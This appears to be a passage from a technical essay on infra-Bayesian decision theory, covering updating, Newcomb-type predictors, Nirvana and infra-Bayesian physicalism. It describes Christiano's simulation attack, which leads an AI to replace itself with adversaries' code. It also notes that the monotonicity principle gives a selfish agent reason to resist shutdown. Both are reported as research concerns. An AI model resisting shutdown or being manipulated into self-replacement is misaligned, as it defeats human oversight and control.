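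*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, one of the founding posts of 2020, extends this result to agents that act repeatedly and whose credal sets depend on their policies. If the agent's behavior is fixed on every history other than the one it has seen, the best continuation under the updated belief also makes the whole policy best under the original belief. Updating twice in a row also has the same effect as updating once on all the evidence.

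When the set has a single member μ, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. L(*f*, *g*) then splits into a part from inside *E* and a part from outside it. The outside part cancels, leaving the expectation of *f* on *E* divided by μ(*E*). A Bayesian can ignore the excluded branches because they add the same amount to every option. With a larger set, that amount varies from member to member, which can change which member is the worst case.

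The bracket takes the place of the probability of the evidence. It is the gap between the best and worst guarantees available once *E* has happened, which measures how much the agent still has at stake. If the gap is zero, nothing the agent does can improve its worst case, and the update is undefined, as Bayes' rule is for evidence of probability zero.

### Rewards on branches that did not happen

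The drawback of this consistency is that the updated belief depends on money the agent can no longer win. If a yellow ball pays *y* dollars instead of $1, then at the start, planning to say "black" guarantees 2*y*/3 dollars and planning to say "red" guarantees 1/3 of a dollar, so "black" is the better plan only when *y* is above 50 cents.

| Payment on yellow | Guarantee from planning black | Guarantee from planning red | Updated belief after "not yellow" |
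|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | red 1/3, black 2/3 |
| 50 cents | 1/3 | 1/3 | not a credal set |
| nothing | 0 | 1/3 | certainly red |

Two players with the same belief about the same urn can hear the same announcement and then act differently, one as if black were twice as likely as red and the other as if the ball were certainly red. On yes-or-no questions, these extreme cases match two older rules for updating imprecise probabilities, Dempster's rule in the $1 case and the Geometric rule in the zero case. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, proved that these rules can contradict each other about whether a piece of evidence widens or narrows a range of probabilities.

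In the 50-cent case, the updated belief values a guaranteed reward of 50 cents at 0.75. After renormalising, values are positions on a scale between the worst and best guarantees still open to the agent, and they need not equal expected amounts of money. This makes the updated belief harder to review than the credal set it came from.

The belief also depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the agent earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

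The coin lands heads. Both environments made this equally likely, and each answer earns 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so an agent that simply conditions sees no difference. The guarantees for whole plans do differ:

| What the agent would have said on tails | Guarantee if it now says "heads" | Guarantee if it now says "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0.25 | 0 |

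The agent should now give the same answer it would have given on tails. If that answer is "tails", its good result in COPY protects it on the tails branch. If that answer is "heads", it has no such protection.

When several systems share a world model, this suggests storing the original credal set and the record of observations separately from any agent's rewards. Each agent can then compute its own updated belief from that set and record. Giving one agent's updated belief to another agent with a different task would be a mistake.

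### Other ways to stay consistent

Some economists would reject this trade-off because they believe a choice should depend only on what can still happen, a principle they call consequentialism. In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed how to keep both consequentialism and dynamic consistency by restricting which credal sets an agent may start with. The sets must be rectangular, meaning that combining any member's probabilities for the next observation with any member's beliefs after it produces another member of the set. The agent can then condition each distribution separately without contradicting its earlier plans.

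The urn's credal set is not rectangular, because the probability of "not yellow", which ranges from 1/3 to 1, rises and falls with the probability of black given "not yellow", which ranges from 0 to 2/3. If every combination of the two is allowed, the probability of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1, although the player knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. With this larger set, planning to say "black" guarantees 0 and planning to say "red" guarantees 1/3, so the player says "red" throughout. This is consistent, but it ignores the only proportion the player knows.

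Rectangular sets fit better when the unknown part of the world can change at every step. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the theory's founders now recommend over their own first posts, describes decision processes of this type. In these processes, a credal set governs each move from one state to the next, and an algorithm can find the best policy over a fixed number of steps.

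In 2007, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed different update rules, which apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected so that the original plan remains best. In the urn example, it would be enough to drop every composition with 15 or fewer black balls. Black's lower probability is then about 0.35, and red's is 1/3. The result is an ordinary credal set, which is easier to interpret than a set of a-measures. But the rule drops the composition with ten black balls to keep the original plan best, even though the host's announcement does not rule it out. This belief therefore also depends on branches that did not happen.

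An agent could also choose a complete policy at the start and never update. By the consistency theorem, it would do just as well, but it would have to plan for every possible history, and there are more than a million of these after 20 yes-or-no observations. Updating lets the agent plan in detail only from the history it is in. It still needs the value of its policy on the other branches, so updating saves it less work than it saves a Bayesian agent.

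No approach to the urn problem keeps all three desirable properties. Ordinary conditioning gives up consistency with earlier plans, rectangular sets give up the preference for known odds, and the infra-Bayesian rule gives up independence from branches that did not happen. If developers want to prove a guarantee about an agent's whole policy, giving up that independence seems the best choice, because the guarantee covers all the branches together.

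### Dilation

Philosophers have raised several objections to imprecise belief, most of them against agents that condition each distribution separately. Roger White published an influential one in 2010. In his example, a player knows nothing about whether a statement X is true. Someone else takes "X" and "not X" and writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" showing.

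Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now that "X" has come up, the coin has landed heads if and only if X is true, so the probability of heads equals the probability of X, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range would have been the same if "not X" had come up, so the player's belief about the coin becomes vaguer whichever side comes up. This widening is called dilation. White argued that a player who knows it will happen should already hold the vague belief.

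The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that an interval leaves out part of the belief. A player who was confident of X should treat seeing "X" as evidence of heads, and one who doubted X should treat it as evidence of tails. The sets of distributions after "X" and after "not X" also differ, although both give heads the range 0 to 1. This makes dilation less mysterious, but a practical problem remains. Suppose that after the toss the player can choose between 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 on heads. With the dilated belief, the ticket's lower expectation is 0, so the player takes the 40 cents. The player would have valued the ticket at 50 cents without looking at the coin, and would therefore pay not to look.

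The infra-Bayesian player compares whole plans. Taking the ticket whichever side shows guarantees 50 cents, and always taking the money guarantees 40. Let *x* be the probability of X. When "X" comes up, the ticket contributes *x*/2 dollars on this branch and the offset for the other branch adds (1 − *x*)/2, so taking the ticket is worth 50 cents for every *x*. Taking the money is worth 0.2 + (1 − *x*)/2 dollars, which falls to 20 cents if X is certain, so the player keeps to the plan and takes the ticket.

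More generally, free information never lowers this player's best guarantee, provided that looking doesn't change the world, because the player can plan to look and then ignore the result. The interval for heads still dilates if someone computes it, but this no longer makes the decision worse.

### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that any agent with imprecise beliefs can turn down a guaranteed gain. In his example, a coin has an unknown bias, and the agent knows that it will be offered two bets in turn. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both wins $5 for certain, but each bet alone has a worst-case expected value of −$10, so a maximin agent that considers them one at a time refuses both.

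The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz distinguishes choosable plans from implementable ones in problems like this, where no relevant information arrives between the choices. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and implementable if the agent could rationally take each step when the time comes. Taking both bets is choosable, but the agent that looks at one bet at a time cannot implement it.

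An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies by their worst-case total reward. Taking both bets earns $5, taking only one could lose $10, and taking neither earns $0, so the agent takes bet A. When it is then offered bet B, it accepts, because accepting guarantees the $5 and refusing could leave it with a $10 loss. Elga had claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could require taking at least one of the bets, but later acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do.

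Elga's complaint still partly holds if the agent does not foresee bet B. The agent then refuses A and later refuses B too. A Bayesian would always take at least one of them, because their expected values add up to $5 whatever probability he gives heads, so at least one must be positive. But a Bayesian who takes only one can lose $10, which is the risk the maximin agent was avoiding.

### Belief inertia and the role of the prior

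The objection that matters most for a learning agent is that a very wide credal set may never get any narrower. Suppose a coin is loaded to land either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and the agent's set contains every probability *x* from 0 to 1 that it favours heads. The coin lands heads. Bayes' rule moves each *x* to

0.9*x* / (0.1 + 0.8*x*).

This leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, and the values in between still fill the whole range. A thousand heads in a row would give the same result. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Isaac Levi discussed it in 1980.

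Inertia did not trouble Peter Walley. He regarded total ignorance as a trivial state that would stay trivial, and noted that evidence can move the bounds of a slightly narrower set. If *x* starts between 0.01 and 0.99, four heads in a row raise the lower bound to 0.985. Seamus Bradley also argues that inertia is no reason to reject imprecise probabilities, which he thinks meet the demands of coherence and learning better than single probabilities do. Another proposal is to discard members of the set that gave the evidence a very small probability.

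The infra-Bayesian update avoids inertia in some games but not in others. Suppose the agent sees one flip and wins $1 for naming the face the coin favours. Naming whichever face comes up guarantees 90 cents, while any plan that ignores the flip guarantees nothing. After heads, if the coin favours heads, the measure has weight 0.9 and the offset is 0, since the agent would have answered wrongly on tails. If the coin favours tails, the weight is 0.1 and the offset is 0.9. Naming heads is therefore worth 0.9 in both cases, whereas naming tails is worth 0 if the coin favours heads and 1 if it favours tails. The agent names heads, following the evidence, even though its initial set gave it no reason to favour either face.

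This depends on the reward the agent would have earned on tails. If the organiser had paid nothing after tails, either answer after heads would have a guarantee of 0, and the agent would have no reason to follow the evidence. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* gives a matching result for events. Without prior information, neither conditioning each member separately nor the Geometric rule can learn from data, however strong the data are.

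A more dependable approach is to give the agent a weighted prior over many hypotheses, each of which may be a set. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves a version of Bayes' theorem for this case. The agent updates each hypothesis separately, multiplies its weight by the value still at stake under it, then rescales the weights. If a hypothesis gives the evidence an exact probability and the reward on the excluded branches is constant, the value at stake is that probability, so the weights change as they would for a Bayesian.

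Suppose an agent facing Kosoy's infinite string of bits gives weight 1/2 to each of two partial hypotheses. Every even-numbered bit is 0 under the first and a fair coin flip under the second. Neither constrains the odd-numbered bits. If the agent sees ten even-numbered bits, all 0, and its reward is constant across the outcomes it didn't see, the weights shift to 1,024 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis. The agent is now almost sure of the pattern in the even-numbered bits but still assumes nothing about the odd-numbered ones.

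The theorem also limits the damage from hopeless hypotheses. If the evidence leaves nothing at stake under a hypothesis, its weight falls to zero and the agent acts on the others. But inertia can persist within each hypothesis, so a modeller who wants an agent to learn something reliably should give the alternatives separate weights. For example, with weight 1/2 on each loading of the coin and a constant reward on the tails branch, seeing one head raises the weight on the heads-favouring coin to 90%.

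## Modelling predictors that respond to the agent's policy

An infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs depend on what it would have done if it had observed something else. Sometimes the environment also depends on what the agent would have done. For example, a bank lends to a business only if it expects repayment. Suppose two businesses have identical records, but the bank has worked out that one would default, so it lends only to the other. A model that predicts each observation from past actions and observations has to give both businesses the same chance of a loan, because their histories are the same.

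Markets and users respond to policies in the same way. If a fund plans to sell everything once a price falls by 10%, traders who discover the plan can push the price down to that point, so the plan affects the price before the fund sells anything. If people know that a chatbot would report certain requests, they stop making those requests, and the chatbot's logs may then contain no evidence of the rule that deterred them.

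Such an environment is policy-dependent, meaning that it responds to the agent's whole policy, including what the policy prescribes in situations that may never arise. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025), Brittany Gelb writes the environment as a function ν(π, *h*), which takes a policy π and the observations *h* so far and gives the probability of each possible next observation.

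### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Omega, the predictor, has already put $1 million in box B if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because nothing the agent does now can change their contents, and taking box A as well adds $1,000 whatever box B holds. Evidential decision theory values an act by the expected result given that the agent does it, and it recommends taking only box B. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) uses a predictor that is right 99% of the time, so the expected result is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking only box B and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Updateless decision theory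 also recommends taking only box B. It picks the policy that looks best before the agent has observed anything, including the policy's effect on anyone who predicts it.

Two other problems separate the evidential and updateless theories. In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict what the owner will do. The blackmailer writes a letter claiming that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay, and sends it only if the claim is true.

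| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Expected results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | both boxes | one box | one box | one box $1,000,000, both $1,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay | pay $4,950, refuse $0 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | refuse | pay −$10,990, refuse −$10,000 |

The evidential owner pays the blackmailer because, once the letter has arrived, paying is excellent evidence that the house has no termites. But the owner's policy affects only when the letter comes, and the chance of termites is 1% whether the policy is to pay or to refuse. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever the house is clean, and one who would refuse gets it only when the house has termites.

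### One environment for each foreseen policy

A reinforcement learner's hypotheses normally give observations in response to actions, so "Omega will predict my policy" is not a hypothesis that such a learner can hold directly. On AXRP, Kosoy explained how a set of ordinary environments can do the same job:

1. Write one environment for each policy that Omega might have foreseen. In each, Omega acts on its prediction whatever the agent later does.
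2. Put all these environments in one set, without probabilities.
3. If the agent's action ever differs from the foreseen one, send the agent to "Nirvana", an imaginary state of infinite reward.
4. Apply the maximin rule.

| Agent's policy | Omega foresaw one box | Omega foresaw both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

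The agent takes one box. Because a wrong prediction leads to infinite reward (Nirvana), the worst case is always one where Omega predicted correctly. Without Nirvana, the worst case would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent would take both. The agent never expects to see Nirvana in practice, and if Omega is as accurate as the model assumes, no observation will conflict with the model.

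The same steps solve counterfactual mugging. If the agent plans to pay and Omega predicted this, the plan is worth $4,950. If Omega predicted a refusal, the coin still has an even chance of landing heads, in which case the agent pays and reaches Nirvana, so this cannot be the worst case. A plan to refuse is worth $0 in the worst case. The agent therefore plans to pay. It still pays after seeing heads, because the offset in the infra-Bayesian update includes what the plan earns on tails.

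A modeller can represent the 99% predictor by letting Omega foresee the policy exactly but fill the box wrongly 1% of the time. The expected payoffs are the same as before, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If the modeller knows only that Omega fills the box correctly at least 90% of the time, taking one box guarantees an expected payoff of at least $900,000, and taking both guarantees at least $1,000.

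Leaving a policy out of the set would be a serious mistake. If no environment has Omega predicting that the agent takes both boxes, then taking both leads to Nirvana in every remaining environment, so the agent will take both. But the number of policies grows quickly. With two actions and thirty possible observations, there are more than a billion, so a practical model would have to group policies by whatever the predictor responds to. For the bank, two groups may be enough, one for policies under which the business would repay and one for policies under which it would not.

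### Predictions that nobody tests

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into box B before it chooses, so its policy must specify what to do if the box is full and what to do if it is empty. In the full-box version, Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only box B after seeing that it is full.

| If B is empty | If B is full | Result with a perfect predictor | Worst case in the model |
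|---|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take B alone | take both | $0 | $0 |
| take both | take B alone | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| take both | take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The policy in the top row should earn a million. In its worst-case environment, Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B full, so it leaves B empty. The agent then takes B alone, as Omega predicted for an empty box. Because the agent never sees B full, it cannot disprove the wrong prediction and so never reaches Nirvana. The maximin agent therefore takes both boxes when B is empty and has no reason to prefer either choice when B is full.

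The method works in the empty-box version, where Omega leaves B empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. The agent plans to take only B if B is empty and both boxes if B is full. If Omega predicted that the agent would take both on seeing B empty, and so left it empty, the agent would take only B and disprove the prediction. The worst case is therefore that B is full, and the agent receives $1,001,000.

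This difference matters outside puzzles. A government that promises to repay depositors after a bank run is in the empty-box position. If depositors wrongly expect it to break the promise, they run, and the government can prove them wrong by paying. A business that wants a loan is in the full-box position. If the bank wrongly expects a default, it refuses the loan, and the business never gets the chance to repay. So the method captures the value of a promise that prevents a disaster, but not the value of being trustworthy to someone who must trust the agent before it can act.

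Diffractor and Vanessa call the condition that separates the two versions pseudocausality. Roughly, what happens must not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Gelb's exact definition requires an optimal policy π* such that every policy whose possible histories all agree with π* is optimal too. The full-box version fails this test. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty B. The policy in the third row would also take both boxes on seeing an empty B, yet it earns $1,000,000, while always taking both boxes earns $1,000.

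Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality might serve as a fairness condition. Decision theorists need such a condition because one can always invent an Omega that punishes a particular kind of agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a fair problem's outcome should depend on what the agent does, not on the algorithm behind its action. But ordinary lending fails pseudocausality when the bank predicts perfectly, so calling all such cases unfair would exempt the theory from having to handle a common kind of situation.

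A little noise removes the failure. Suppose Omega sometimes fills box B even when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes. A wrong prediction about what the agent does when box B is full might then be tested, and because the reward in Nirvana is infinite, any chance of a test is enough to rule out that prediction as the worst case. A bank that grants a few loans at random would give the business a similar chance to prove a prediction wrong.

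If the environment has no noise, the modeller can try to add some. Kosoy described two ways to do this and called both a little hacky. One replaces zero probabilities with infinitesimal ones, which complicates the mathematics a lot. The other uses a biased coin that occasionally flips the agent's intended action. Omega foresees the intention, and the box is full or empty depending on the action after the flip. If Omega wrongly foresees two-boxing, it will still sometimes fill the box, so the agent can disprove the prediction. Learning agents often need random exploration anyway, so the noise may not reduce performance much. But this only works if the predictor responds to the flipped action. For example, a bank that looked only at what the business intended would never make the loan that would test its prediction.

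### Contradictions in place of Nirvana

Gelb's reformulation drops the imaginary state. It uses losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and replaces probability distributions with "contributions", whose total may be less than 1. The difference between the total and 1 is the probability of a logical contradiction. The model is a fuzzy version of a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which a hidden state changes with each action and the agent sees only part of it. Here the hidden state records the foreseen policy and the observations so far, but the agent remains outside the model.

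Each round begins with no assumption about which policy the predictor foresaw. As long as the agent's actions match the foreseen policy, ν gives the probabilities of the next observation. If an action differs from that policy, the model has no next state, and the probability of that history disappears.

The agent's belief is a closed, convex set of contributions, which are measures with total probability at most 1. The agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over this set. The set must contain every contribution smaller than one of its members, but adding these never increases the worst-case loss. The belief defines a fuzzy set of distributions, where a distribution's degree of membership is the largest factor by which it can be scaled and stay in the belief. Missing probability adds no loss, so it has the same effect as receiving the maximum reward with that probability.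 Apart from normalisation, these are the cohomogeneous beliefs, which generalise a game that might end early with the maximum reward.

XOR blackmail shows the calculation at work. Count termite damage as a loss of 1 and a $1,000 payment as 0.001.

| Owner's policy | Blackmailer foresaw payment | Blackmailer foresaw refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
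| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top right environment, the letter arrives 1% of the time and the owner pays, which contradicts the prediction, so that 1% is removed. In the bottom left environment, the letter arrives 99% of the time and the owner refuses, which removes that 99% and leaves only the 1% with termites and no letter. Refusing has a smaller worst-case loss than paying, by the equivalent of $990.

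The reformulation removes Nirvana and also comes with a theorem about repeated play. If an agent repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem, the best worst-case loss in the model converges to the best true expected loss as the weight the agent gives future rounds approaches the weight it gives the present one. Policies that become optimal in the model also become optimal for the real problem. The proof relies on the fact that any wrong prediction that would hurt an agent following the right policy also risks a contradiction. Each such prediction shrinks the remaining probability by at least a fixed factor, so the worst case can include only a limited number of them.

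Without infinite reward, the agent may need many rounds to benefit. In the full-box version with 1% noise, losses can be scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 0 and $0 counts as 1. In a single round, an agent that always takes both boxes has a worst-case loss of about 0.99, and so does an agent that takes B alone only when it is full. Over 1,000 rounds, the first agent's loss still averages 0.99. The second agent's worst case is now that Omega mispredicts it in about 100 rounds, but by then only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability is left, so its average loss is about 0.04. The full-box version without noise still fails however many rounds the agent plays.

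A commenter pointed out that contributions correspond one-to-one to the weighted probability measures of Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung, who proposed minimising weighted regret. The reply was that Gelb's rule instead minimises worst-case loss, because minimising regret works poorly for learning in environments where the agent's actions change the state.

### Whether a Bayesian could do as well

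The most obvious objection to Nirvana is that its infinite reward is artificial. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, told Kosoy that it seemed like a kind of hack. Kosoy agreed that it began as an ad hoc idea, but said that it follows naturally once the theory allows empty sets of distributions. An empty set represents an impossible event, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so an agent that judges plans by their worst case ignores impossible events. An agent that judged plans by their best case would also ignore them, because the maximum over an empty set is minus infinity.

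This answers the mathematical objection, but the modeller still has to assume that the predictor cannot be wrong. That assumption holds for Omega by definition, but not for a bank with an outdated credit model. If the agent takes only box B and finds it empty, the hypothesis of a perfect predictor is ruled out. An agent with other hypotheses in its prior can recover, because updating reduces the weight of the failed hypothesis to zero, but it has already passed up the $1,000.

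A second objection is that a Bayesian who used updateless decision theory would do just as well. Given the function ν, such an agent can calculate the expected result of every policy and pick the best. Gelb defines the optimal policy for a problem this way, without a credal set. The calculation solves every problem above, including the full-box version that the infra-Bayesian agent fails. Gelb accepts that infra-Bayesian decision theory approximates functional decision theory, which is closely related to updateless decision theory and gets all these examples right. The objection succeeds for problems that are already fully specified.

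The defenders' answer concerns agents that must learn what problem they face. Kosoy said that updateless decision theory had never had a complete mathematical definition, and that discussions of these puzzles usually start from something like a causal diagram. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead learn the problem from repeated play. If the model of Newcomb's problem is among its hypotheses, it has to learn to take one box to keep its regret low. Gelb adds that a learning agent can run the theory as code, and a small 2026 program by Aryal and colleagues faces a simulated Newcomb problem.

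That is an advantage over an informal theory, but a Bayesian could also put several candidate functions ν in a prior and learn which one fits. This is possible for small puzzles but becomes difficult when the predictor is too complex to describe, as Omega could be in the two-question bet. A Bayesian could still use a simple ν that treats Omega's prediction as always correct, but would need probabilities for everything else Omega might do, which the infra-Bayesian agent can leave open. The case for using a set is therefore strongest when the modeller knows what a predictor responds to but little else about it.

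## Deciding whether the agent stands inside its own model

Gelb's model of a predictor leaves out the agent, as do most world models. They draw a Cartesian boundary between the agent and everything else, with observations coming in and actions going out. A real agent is a program running on hardware that people can copy, alter or switch off. A modeller therefore has to decide whether to keep the boundary or describe the agent as one more physical process. The problem of learning about the world without such a boundary is called naturalized induction.

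### Bridge rules and their cost

The laws of physics describe particles and fields, not a particular camera's pixels. To predict what an agent will observe, a model with a boundary also needs bridge rules, which translate physical states into observations, and actions into physical changes. For a robot, one rule might give the camera's pixel values as a function of the light around it, and another might give an arm's movement as a function of the signal sent to a motor.

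Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that these bridge rules get in the way of learning. An agent that learns from a very broad prior has to favour simple hypotheses, but even if the laws of physics are simple, the laws and bridge rules together are not. One objection is that an ideal predictor makes only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes in learning a kilobyte of bridge rules, but Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can make far more. If an agent has to guess an *n*-bit password and a wrong guess reveals only that it is wrong, the number of attempts it needs grows like 2ⁿ, so ten more bits multiply it by about a thousand.

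Bridge rules also distort which hypotheses look simple. In episode 14 of Filan's AXRP podcast (2022), Kosoy imagined someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might hypothesize that physics is normal until every pixel goes black, after which a constant of nature changes. This change adds little complexity to a hypothesis about pixels, but it is absurdly contrived as a claim about physics because it makes a fundamental law depend on one camera.

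Paul Christiano has described a way for an adversary to exploit the same weakness. Suppose that beings in a hypothetical universe want to influence ours. They simulate our AI and write its simulated observations somewhere that is easy to specify in their physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. The hypothesis that the AI is in this simulation then needs shorter bridge rules than the true hypothesis. A saving of 100 bits would make the simulation hypothesis 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely as the true one under a simplicity prior. The simulation matches reality until a moment the beings choose, when the hypothesis predicts a disaster unless the AI replaces itself with a program they have designed. The AI finds out that the prediction was false only after it has replaced itself.

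Kosoy admits that this sounds very strange but says it becomes more convincing the more one thinks about it. The attack works only if the AI's prior includes such universes and the AI can work out what their inhabitants want. A model with a short list of human-written hypotheses would not include such universes by accident.

### Joint beliefs about physics and computation

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the boundary between the agent and its environment. Each hypothesis includes a set of possible physical states, which it may describe in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields. It also includes a list of programs and every combination of outputs they might have. Kosoy and Appel call each combination a computational universe. One program that outputs 0 or 1 gives two computational universes, and ten such programs give 1,024.

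The hypothesis is a joint belief about the computational universe and the physical state. No agent can work out every calculation in advance, so the belief can leave the outputs of programs open while still connecting them to the physical world. For example, someone who starts a long calculation doesn't know the answer but expects the screen to show it. The belief is a set of contributions, as in Gelb's model, and the agent again minimises its worst-case loss.

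### The bridge transform

The bridge transform determines from such a hypothesis which programs the universe is running. A program counts as running if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

Suppose there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that shows one digit. The agent has no probabilities for the output, but its hypothesis gives probabilities for the screen:

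| Screen | If the output is 0 | If the output is 1 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| shows 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| total | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The two distributions overlap by 0.3. This part of the screen's behaviour is the same whatever the output, so it could occur even if nothing ran the program. The remaining 0.7 always matches the output, so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove in general that, for one program with two outputs, the highest probability that the program is not running equals the overlap, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

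With more programs, the transform has to keep track of what the physical world reveals about all of them together. It does this in three steps:

1. To each pair of a computational universe and a physical state, add a set α of computational universes, which must include the true one. These are the universes that the physical facts do not distinguish.
2. Change the programs' outputs by any rule, leave the physical state and α as they were, and discard every case in which the new outputs fall outside α.
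3. Accept the assignment of sets only if, for every such rule, what remains still belongs to the original belief.

In the example, α = {0, 1} means that the program is not running. Suppose the output is 0 and the screen shows 0 with probability 0.9. Up to 0.2 of that probability may have α = {0, 1}. If the output changes to 1, that 0.2 remains, and the hypothesis allows the screen to show 0 with probability 0.2 in that case. Assigning probability 0.3 to α = {0, 1} would fail the test, because the hypothesis does not allow the screen to show 0 that often when the output is 1.

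This only works if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. If it already knows that a program calculating 2 + 2 outputs 4, it has no alternative output to compare, and the transform counts the program as running everywhere. A single probability distribution over outputs has nearly the same effect, so a Bayesian version of the theory would treat almost every program as always running.

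An agent with several hypotheses has to transform each one before mixing them. Suppose the screen always shows the program's output under one hypothesis and always shows the opposite under another. The program is running under both. But if the agent first mixes them in equal parts and doesn't keep track of which hypothesis applies, the screen shows each digit half the time regardless of the output, and the program seems not to be running.

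### How an agent finds itself

A physicalist agent uses the bridge transform to look for its own source code, which takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent checks whether the physical world would be different if its code, given a red room as input, returned "lift the left hand" instead of "lift the right hand". If so, the universe under that hypothesis is running the agent's code on that input, and the agent can expect to see a red room.

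Because the agent knows what program it is, it does not need bridge rules to specify its location in a hypothesis. It can also consider hypotheses about how it came to exist, whereas a Cartesian agent takes its existence for granted. A hypothesis in which nothing runs the agent has little effect on its choices, since its policy changes nothing there. The number of copies of the agent with the same history makes no difference to its choices. Kosoy argues that no clear line separates two computers running the same program from a single computer that performs each step twice to catch errors.

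An agent without a boundary also has to decide which copies of itself it controls. Someone might run its code with false memories, and if the agent took responsibility for what those copies did, it could never trust its own memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore tentatively define the agent as responsible for its action after a history only if the universe also ran it at every earlier point in that history.

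### Losses over computations

A Cartesian agent's loss is usually a function of its own observations and actions, whereas a physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs and what they output. A physicalist agent that wants diamonds, for example, needs a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined, and it wants the universe to run computations in which that theory produces diamonds. This lets agents with different sensors want the same things, but it also makes a simulated diamond worth as much as a real one. Someone writing a safety requirement for a power grid would probably not want it to be met by a simulated grid that stays up.

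Kosoy and Appel checked that physicalism reproduces the ordinary results, as it should, for environments that respond only to the agent's actions. In these environments, translating a Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one leaves the loss of every policy unchanged. This can fail when the environment contains a predictor. For example, if Omega predicts a selfish agent by simulating it, the agent may count what happens in the simulation as happening to itself.

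### The monotonicity principle

The theory's best-known difficulty is the monotonicity principle, which restricts what an agent can want by requiring that its loss never increase when the universe runs more programs. An agent that cares only about whether it sees a red room and whether it sees a green room must rank seeing neither as the worst outcome (or tied for it) and seeing both as the best.

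The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal computations that the current one leaves out. Since the agent always plans for the worst case, it can act to keep a computation going but not to prevent one. Suppose the program behind the screen simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can leave the computer alone or unplug it, which stops the screen from depending on the program. Either way, the program might still be running somewhere, so the worst-case loss is 1 and the agent has no reason to unplug the computer. If the agent instead loses 1 when the program doesn't run, the worst-case loss is 0.3 for leaving the computer alone and 1 for unplugging it, so the agent leaves it alone.

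The destruction of everything that matters is then always the worst outcome, and adding a world full of misery never makes things worse. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the practical harm might be small. An AI that adopted a user's values with this restriction would choose wrongly between destroying everything and allowing something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something else had already gone badly wrong. A safety model has to handle such cases, so this argument offers little reassurance.

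### Proposed repairs

Kosoy and Appel considered several responses in 2021. One is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. Another is to keep only the maximal elements of the transformed belief, which is a simple way to remove the restriction. But a more detailed hypothesis would then not always give a more informative answer about which programs are running, and they expect this to interfere with learning. A preference for death over great suffering might also be consistent with the principle, if it reflects doubt that death is really the end.

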